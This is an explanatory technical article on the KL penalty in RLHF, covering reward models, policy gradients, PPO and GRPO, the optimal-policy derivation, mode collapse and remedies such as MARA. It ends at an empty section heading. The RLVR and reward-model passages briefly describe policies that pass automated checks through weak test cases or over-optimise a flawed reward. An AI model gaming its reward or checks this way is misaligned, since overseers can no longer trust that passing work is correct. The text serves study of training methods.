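# The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the objective and how it is enforced

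## Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The standard objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts further from a fixed reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift, so the term is called the KL penalty.

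The KL penalty is a single term in the objective, but it is implemented in several ways. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that some common versions do not update the model in the direction the formula implies. Understanding why requires a few facts about probability and about how these algorithms compute a gradient.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

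π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is therefore a policy, with the prompt x as the situation and the response y, which has T tokens, as the action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sets the problem up this way for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Below, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. When only one prompt is involved, x is omitted and the policy is written π(y).

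An action can be defined as a whole response or as a single token, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a "bandit" environment, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treats each token as a time step, although the reward arrives only when the summary is complete. Both definitions give a response the same probability, but the choice matters when an algorithm has to divide a penalty among the tokens.

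Real models have far too many possible responses to list, but a toy case with two of them is enough for most of the arguments about the penalty. Suppose a prompt admits only the responses A and B. The reference policy gives each of them probability one half, and training has since moved the policy towards A:

π = (0.8, 0.2), π_ref = (0.5, 0.5)

### Where the reward comes from

The RLHF pipeline has three stages, and the standard example is the InstructGPT models of Ouyang and colleagues. First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts to imitate those answers. This produced the supervised model.

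For the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair in which the labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Minimising this loss makes the difference between two responses' rewards an estimate of the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. A difference of 2, for instance, means a predicted probability of about 88% that the labeler prefers the first. The loss depends only on differences, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. The team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

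In the third stage, the supervised model became the starting policy, and reinforcement learning raised its reward on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. A frozen copy of the supervised model served as the reference for the KL penalty. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward in this pipeline is only a rough measure of human preference, though. The training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data about 70% of the time. A policy optimized hard enough against such a reward can end up producing outputs for which the score is a poor measure of what people prefer.

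When a program can check the answer, there is no need to learn a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this approach. The recipe keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function that returns 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts covered school arithmetic, harder mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds unit tests for code, proof checking, database lookup and games to the list of suitable domains. By its account, RLVR removes reward-model error, and the one remaining failure is a response that passes the check without being right, for example by exploiting weak test cases. Removing reward-model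 error is a real improvement, but this account understates the remaining problem if the checks are poorly designed.

### KL divergence

For two distributions over responses, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

In words: draw a response from π, ask how many times more likely it is under π than under π_ref, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For the two-response example,

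KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats

The contribution from B is negative because the policy now assigns B a lower probability than the reference does. Individual log-ratios can be positive or negative, but their average under π is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A fifth of a nat is tiny compared with the divergences in actual training. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for a policy that wrote 24-token continuations. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, a typical continuation is some 3,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. The divergence averages a third of a nat per token, so a factor of only about 1.4 at each token compounds to roughly 3,000 over the whole continuation.

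KL divergence is not a distance, because swapping its arguments changes the answer. Averaged over the reference's samples instead, the example gives

KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats

The gap between the two divergences is small here, but it grows without limit as the policy concentrates on A. At (0.99, 0.01), KL(π‖π_ref) is about 0.64 and KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.61. As the probability of A approaches 1, the first approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the second goes to infinity.

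RLHF uses the first direction, KL(π‖π_ref), which the literature calls the reverse KL; KL(π_ref‖π) is the forward KL. The reverse KL stays finite if the policy stops producing a response that is probable under the reference. But it can become very large if the policy produces text that has almost zero probability under the reference, because the ratio inside the logarithm is then very large. The reverse KL is also convenient because it is an average over the policy's own responses, which training generates anyway.

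Nobody computes the sum exactly for whole responses, because with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens. Programs instead estimate the divergence from sampled responses, using one of three formulas called k1, k2 and k3.

### The policy gradient

Training changes the model's weights, written θ, in whatever direction raises the average reward J(θ) = Σ_y π(y) r(y). Differentiating the sum directly gives Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y), which is no help, since it runs over all those responses. The way out is an identity from the chain rule, ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), or equivalently ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting it turns the sum back into an average over the policy's own samples:

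∇J = Σ_y π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, a program samples responses, scores them and averages the results. The factor ∇log π(y) is called the score function. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely, with the reward setting the size and sign of the step.

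The derivation assumes that r(y) is a fixed number for each response. A learned reward or the result of an automated check meets this assumption because neither depends on θ. But the KL penalty contains log π, which depends on θ, so differentiating the penalty produces an additional term, the path-wise derivative. Most problems in implementing the penalty come from this term.

One property of the score function does a great deal of work in everything that follows. Its average over the policy's own samples is zero:

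E[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so making some responses more likely must make others less likely, and the score averages to zero under the policy. In the toy example, let a single parameter θ set π(A) = σ(θ), where θ = log 4 gives the 0.8 above. The score is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and its average is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−0.8) = 0.

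It follows that a constant b may come off every reward without changing the expected gradient, because E[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b · 0. The constant is a baseline, and its purpose is to reduce noise. Suppose that A earns 11 and B earns 10. The true gradient is 0.8 · 11 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 10 · (−0.8) = 0.16, a mild push towards A. But a single sample of A gives an estimate of 2.2 and a single sample of B gives −8, so the estimates scatter with a standard deviation of about 4 around a mean of 0.16. Subtract the average reward, 10.8, and the two estimates become 0.04 and 0.64. Their mean is still 0.16, the standard deviation has dropped to 0.24, and both now point the right way. (The average reward is not even the best choice here. A baseline of 10.2 makes both estimates exactly 0.16.)

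The baseline may vary from prompt to prompt, but it must not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. If it does, it no longer factors out of the average and may not cancel. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a response, or a single token, is than the policy's average from the same starting point.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games, is the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and the algorithm corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(token)/π_old(token), where π_old is the policy that did the sampling. For each token it maximises

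min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has gone from probability 0.50 to more than 0.60, its gradient is zero and the batch pushes it no further; a token with negative advantage stops in the same way below 0.40. If the policy has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the gradient on so that it can come back. On seven robotics tasks clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The advantage comes from a value function, a second network that predicts the reward still to come at each token and so acts as a learned baseline. In RLHF this network is often about as large as the policy, and the KL penalty usually enters as a deduction from the reward at every token.

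Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, removes the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in that paper, and gives each response with reward r the advantage (r − mean)/std, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. A single correct response among 64 would get nearly 8. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore also changes how much each question counts. A group with identical rewards provides no learning signal from the rewards, and the recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards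 groups that are all correct or all wrong. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, in the k3 form. *DeepSeekMath* covers this move in one sentence, explaining that it keeps the advantage calculation simple. Training raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems use GRPO, so placing the KL penalty in the loss has become widespread.

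### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for large language models. It descends from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, which appeared at a conference in 2017 and often carries that date, brought the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. Their main test case was music. A network trained to predict the next note of a melody produced tunes that wandered without a theme, so they added rewards based on rules of music theory. They did not trust those rules to capture everything that makes a melody good, and they did not want reinforcement learning to overwrite what the network had learned from real tunes. So they kept a fixed copy of the original network as the prior p and trained a new policy q to maximise

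E[r]/c − KL(q‖p)

Multiplying through by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of today's coefficient β. Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same penalty to chatbots that learned from a fixed set of human conversations, with rewards based on signals such as the user's sentiment and the length of the chat.

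Later in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues, citing both papers, combined the penalty with PPO and a reward model trained on human comparisons, subtracting β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] from the reward. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it works like an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its outputs varied; it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid; and in their style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the first two reasons for summarisation, using a supervised summariser as the reference instead of a general language model. In the later InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model.

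## The RLHF objective and the policy that maximises it

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

Both averages run over the training prompts x and the policy's own responses y, and the reward r and the frozen reference π_ref are as before. The coefficient β is a positive number that converts divergence into units of reward, and it acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a policy 8 nats from the reference needs an average reward 0.8 higher than the reference's to match its value under the objective.

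The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, since doubling both doubles J for every policy. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. The Tulu 3 recipe gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so a β of 0.05 there is equivalent to 0.005 in a system that gives a reward of 1.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or splits it in any way among responses that tie for the top, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Better exploration or a better reward wouldn't prevent it. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible response, the optimal policy would still give the same response every time. Korbak et al. concede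 that a translator or summariser may need only the single best output, but even then a full distribution is useful because it lets people measure how uncertain the model is.

### Deriving the optimal policy

We can maximise the objective separately for each prompt, so we fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. We also assume that π can be any probability distribution over responses, even one that a real network could not represent. We then choose the probabilities π(y) to maximise J, subject to their summing to one.

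A Lagrange multiplier handles the constraint. The method adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown coefficient λ, sets the derivative for each π(y) to zero, and chooses λ at the end so that the probabilities sum correctly:

L = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] + λ( 1 − Σ_y π(y) )

∂L/∂π(y) = r(y) − β log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − β − λ = 0

(The lone −β comes from the π(y) inside the logarithm, whose derivative 1/π(y) cancels the π(y) in front.) Solving for π(y) gives

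π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so it only normalises the distribution. Writing it as 1/Z gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = (1/Z) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

J is strictly concave in π, so this policy is the only one that maximises it. A response that the reference policy can't produce still has zero probability, because giving it any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

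The derivative condition implies that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] equals β log Z for every response. If one response has a higher reward than another, its penalty is higher by the same amount, so moving probability between them does not increase the objective.

In the two-response example, let A earn 1 and B earn 0, with the reference at one half each. The optimal odds of A over B are then exp(1/β). To get the policy (0.8, 0.2) from earlier, the odds must be 4, which requires β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721. Other values of β give other optima:

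| β | Odds of A over B | π*(A) | π*(B) | KL(π*‖π_ref) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 |
| 0.721 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.543 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.693 |

At β = 0.1, the policy almost never writes B even though the penalty is still on, because the penalty for total collapse is finite. Always writing A gives a KL divergence of log 2 nats, a penalty of 0.07 in reward, and raises the average reward by 0.5. In general, putting all the probability on a single response y incurs a penalty of −β log π_ref(y), which a small enough β makes small for any response the reference can produce.

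### Training as distribution matching

Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of policies:

r(y) = β log[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

Putting this into the objective makes π_ref cancel:

J(π) = E[ β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*, which reaches its minimum of zero at π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on black-box agents, uses this identity to prove the formula for π* without calculus.

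There are now two divergences, and they are easy to confuse. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty, and it measures how far the policy has moved from its reference. KL(π‖π*) measures how far the policy still is from its target. Training usually starts at π = π_ref, where the penalty is zero and the distance to the target is not. Since β log Z is constant, the gradients obey

∇J = −β ∇KL(π‖π*)

An implementation of the penalty is faithful to the objective if its average update points in this direction.

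The identity holds in the toy example. With β = 0.721, Z is 2.5 and β log Z is 0.661. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.8 and a KL penalty of 0.721 · 0.193 ≈ 0.139, so its objective value is also 0.661. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective value is 0.5. The gap of 0.161 is β times KL(π_ref‖π*), the forward KL of 0.223 nats computed earlier.

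Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, puts this last relation to work. In general,

β log Z = E_ref[ r(y) ] + β KL(π_ref‖π*)

where E_ref averages over the reference's samples. Like the KL divergence, Z is a sum over too many responses to compute, but a program can estimate a mean reward from samples. The divergence still contains the unknown π*, so Zhang replaces π* with the current policy, which makes the expression exact once training has reached the target.

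The rearranged formula gives one equation per response, with log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] on one side and the reward minus a constant on the other, so Zhang fits the log-ratio by least squares instead of following the policy gradient. Zhang's reference is also the policy that generated the data, not a frozen model. Both approaches have the same solution if the network can represent π*. Otherwise they may settle on different policies, because the policy gradient minimises KL(π‖π*) while the regression minimises an average of the squared log-ratio of π to π*. Throughout this section, π* is the best of all distributions, and a trained network may only get close to it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same formula to write the reward as β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant that cancels when two responses to one prompt are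 compared.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the penalty should be understood this way. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the likelihood, Z is the normalising constant, and π* is the posterior. In the toy case, the prior odds of A over B are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1.

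To make the likelihood an actual probability, Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. This costs nothing when rewards have a maximum, since subtracting it from all of them leaves π* unchanged. They then define an event O, that the output is good, with probability exp(r(y)) given the response y, taking β = 1. If r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, for instance, π* is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. The objective appears when one tries to bound the probability of O under the prior:

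log P(O) = log Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) ≥ E[ r(y) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The inequality holds for any π. Adjusting π to raise the right-hand side until it equals the left is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too large to compute.

On this reading, β sets how strongly the evidence counts. Halving β squares the likelihood, as though the same evidence had arrived twice independently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update, and a vanishing one as treating the observation as absolute truth. For example, when a reward model is trained on comparisons, the difference in reward between two responses estimates the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. At β = 1, π* multiplies the reference policy's odds by these labeler odds. A reward difference of 2 therefore multiplies the reference's odds by about 7 at β = 1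 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.1, which turns a mild human preference into a near-certainty.

Korbak and colleagues also point out that choosing the target and sampling from it are separate problems. Reinforcement learning is only one way to solve the second. Another is to sample from the reference and discard some of the responses. With β = 0.721, keeping every A and a quarter of the Bs turns 1,000 drafts into 500 As and 125 Bs, which gives exactly (0.8, 0.2) with no training. This is inefficient when good responses are rare, because almost every draft is discarded. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and apply a per-token version of the formula during generation. They multiply each candidate token's probability by the exponential of a novelty score, so that parallel attempts at the same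 problem differ more from one another.

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation leads to collapse, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well, so the divergence must account for the success. But the identity is an equality, so the objective can be described either as reinforcement learning or as Bayesian inference. The Bayesian description shows the target more clearly. It doesn't by itself justify their claim that the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity, because a posterior under overwhelming evidence can be as narrow as the collapse they warn about. They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that it doesn't explain why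 reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly with the square root of the divergence.

### What the optimum does to two competing responses

Dividing π*(a) by π*(b) removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

log[ π*(a)/π*(b) ] = log[ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this log-odds formula. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's outputs less varied, and many researchers had treated this as a flaw in training. GX-Chen and colleagues concluded that even a perfect optimiser would do no better in common settings.

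Suppose the reference policy gives answers a and b equal probability, but a has a slightly higher reward. Under the optimal policy, the odds of a over b are exp((r(a) − r(b))/β), so they grow exponentially with the reward gap. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as b. Learned reward models rarely give two good answers the same score, so a small β makes the optimal policy concentrate on whichever answer happens to score highest.

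When two responses have equal rewards, as two correct answers do under RLVR, the reward term vanishes and their odds under the optimal policy equal their odds under the reference. If one correct solution is 15 times as likely as another under the reference, it is also 15 times as likely under the optimal policy. Changing β does not affect this ratio, though lowering it makes wrong answers less likely. *SAGE* (2026) bases its criticism of RLVR on the same property. The update multiplies the reference's probabilities, so rare but correct lines of reasoning stay rare next to common ones.

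If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct as β falls towards zero. How small β must be to get close to that limit depends on how often the reference succeeds. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves a problem 99.6% of the time if the reference solves it 1% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the reference solves it once in a million attempts.

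When the rewards and the reference probabilities both differ, a and b come out equally likely at exactly one value of β:

β = ( r(b) − r(a) ) / ( log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b) )

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy policy over 100 tokens. One peak had reward 0.75 and reference log probability −4.05, and the other had reward 1.0 and log probability −5.95. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the policy switched from the first peak to the second as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The balance is delicate for long responses. If two of them differ by 20 nats under the reference, a reward advantage of 0.02 for the less likely one cancels the difference at β = 0.001, and a slightly larger advantage makes the policy strongly favour it.

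### Is the collapse in the objective?

The optimal policy π* gives every response nonzero probability whenever the reference does, but that probability can be too small to prevent mode collapse. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, B is expected only once in about 22,000 samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the nonzero probabilities that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

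The word "designed" in the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy is only as lopsided as the reference policy. One of their own experiments used equal rewards. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

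The optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't fully explain the result. The penalty is probably too weak to prevent drift among equally rewarded answers. If the base model chooses 1 in 70% of its valid responses, a policy that never chooses 2 adds 0.36 nats to the KL divergence, which at β = 0.001 is equivalent to less than 0.0004 of reward. Sampling noise can easily outweigh a difference that small.

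*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity to minimising the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). Textbooks call this "mode-seeking" because a policy that can't match a target p with several peaks tends to pick one. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this tendency depends on the policy being too simple for its target. When they fitted a single bell curve to a two-peaked target, minimising the reverse KL selected one peak. When they fitted a flexible distribution, minimising the KL in either direction recovered both peaks. They think diversity is lost because π* itself often has only one substantial peak.

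*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) offers what looks like counter-evidence. In its experiments, models trained with a reverse-KL penalty produced one style of solution, while a forward-KL penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), produced several. The reverse-KL models also got worse at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. But changing the penalty changes the target as well. With a forward-KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show, the optimum is

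π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. (This is also where GRPO's k3 term in the loss leads when samples are fresh.) In the toy example at β = 0.1, B keeps about 4.8% under this penalty, against 0.0045% under the reverse KL. The experiment therefore fits either explanation. The later conference version of the paper, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, takes a more measured line on this point: the penalty determines both the target and the divergence that training minimises.

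### Changing the target

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows directly from the condition for a tie. In each batch, the program selects the responses whose reward exceeds a threshold and takes as its anchor z the one with the highest probability under the reference. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

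Substituting this into the formula for π* gives every good response the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β), and does not change the weights of the others. The change in reward can be tiny. To give a correct solution the same weight as one that is 15 times as common, MARA adds β log 15 to its reward, which is 0.0027 at β = 0.001.

In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often while still learning the format. A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward, then scored it with a different reward model on new prompts. MARA scored 1.45 with the reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with the forward-KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, the policy-gradient method that MARA modifies. The diversity results were less clear. Out of ten answers per prompt, the reverse-KL version averaged 4.14 distinct ones and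 RLOO averaged 3.88, each with a standard error of about 0.24. The reverse-KL version came last on a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. The forward-KL version did better, averaging 4.62 distinct answers, so the type of divergence made some difference even here.

The third test was drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulator scores them. With 10,000 evaluations allowed, MARA raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. These gains came at one setting of the baseline's reward scale. At the next higher setting, MARA found fewer molecules than the baseline in three of four comparisons. Overall, the experiments support the mathematics most clearly in the simplest task, and the benefits elsewhere are modest and uneven.

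*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the reward term instead. It argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy to collapse, and that the KL penalty counteracts this but needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the policy, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. The penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near its reference.

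By design, among high-scoring responses, MARA removes the preference for text that is likely under the reference policy. A clumsy correct answer gets the same target probability as a clear one, and so does an answer that scores highly only because of an error in the reward model. This may be harmless when the reward is a reliable check on short answers. With a learned reward, MARA weakens the penalty on the unusual, high-scoring responses that the penalty was meant to restrain.

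## Why the penalty is a constraint to a reference policy

The RLHF objective charges β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. An equivalent formulation replaces this price with a budget ε:

maximise E[ r(y) ] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε

Both versions keep the policy close to one fixed distribution. This distinguishes the KL penalty from the entropy bonus and the limit on step size, which resemble it.

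### A price and a budget

To solve the capped problem, attach a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the constraint and maximise

E[ r(y) ] − β( KL(π‖π_ref) − ε )

For a given β, the βε term in the Lagrangian doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π*, the optimum of the penalised objective. β is then chosen so that KL(π*‖π_ref) equals ε. If π can be any distribution, this method solves the constrained problem exactly, because average reward is linear in π, the divergence is convex in π, and the reference policy's divergence from itself is zero, which is strictly below the cap ε.

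In the two-response example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, a budget of 0.193 nats lets the policy move as far as (0.8, 0.2), which is also the optimum of the penalized objective at β = 0.721. The multiplier β is the rate at which reward grows with the budget at that point. Shifting a little more probability to A uses log 4 ≈ 1.386 nats per unit of reward gained, so reward grows by 1/1.386 ≈ 0.721 per extra nat. Once the budget reaches log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the policy can produce A every time and the matching β is zero.

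The β that matches a given ε depends on the reward function and the prompt. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the capped policy stays at (0.8, 0.2), because the cap does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The penalised policy, with β still at 0.721, moves to odds of over a million to one.

Prompts differ in the same way. Suppose a second prompt also has two responses, but their rewards differ by only 0.1. With a shared β of 0.721, the policy moves to (0.8, 0.2) on the first prompt and to about (0.535, 0.465) on the second, a divergence of 0.002 nats. A separate cap of 0.193 nats for each prompt would push both to (0.8, 0.2), so a reward difference that may be noise would move the policy as far as a clear one. The shared price looks like the better design here. (A single cap on the average over prompts behaves like a shared β.)

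A budget makes runs easier to compare, though. With a fixed β, the divergence starts at zero and rises during training, so its final value depends on when training stops as well as on β. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a particular divergence, so their program adjusted β during training by up to 2% per update, raising it when the measured divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. Lambert points out in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that, with this adjustment, runs with different random seeds reach the same divergence. The set of policies that a real network can represent isn't convex, so some budgets may have no matching β.

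### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

Expanding the logarithm splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) − E[ log π_ref(y) ], with H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y)

The entropy H(π) is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Subtracting β KL(π‖π_ref) therefore adds β H(π) to the objective and β log π_ref(y) to the reward of each response y. The entropy term is the bonus that Ziegler and colleagues had in mind, and the other term favours text that is likely under the reference. For the policy (0.8, 0.2) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is 0.500 nats and −E[log π_ref] is 0.693 nats, so the KL divergence is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats.

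If the entropy term were missing, the objective would be a plain average of r(y) + β log π_ref(y), and the best policy would always write whichever response scored highest on that sum. If the reference term were missing, only an entropy bonus would remain, and this is the special case of a uniform reference. When each of N responses has reference probability 1/N, −E[log π_ref] is log N for every policy, so

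KL(π‖π_ref) = log N − H(π)

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) also notes that, in reinforcement learning generally, entropy regularisation is a special case of KL regularisation.

A uniform reference policy is a sensible default for an Atari game with 18 actions, but not for language, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. GPT-2 has about e²⁶⁰ possible continuations of 24 tokens. If fluent text allows about 20 plausible choices at each token, about e⁷² of these continuations are fluent, and there are about 10⁸¹ gibberish continuations for each fluent one. Under an entropy bonus, the optimal policy weights every string by exp(r/β). At β = 0.05, fluent text would make up half of the output only if its reward were 9.4 higher than that of gibberish. For a response of 500 tokens, the gap would have to be nearly 200. A reward model trained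 on rankings of fluent answers may not distinguish fluent text from gibberish at all, but the log π_ref term does so at every token.

The KL penalty can reduce the policy's entropy. Suppose two responses have equal rewards, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives each 0.5. An entropy bonus would leave the current policy unchanged, but the KL penalty moves it to (0.9, 0.1), which lowers its entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats.

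### Why a limit on step size is not enough

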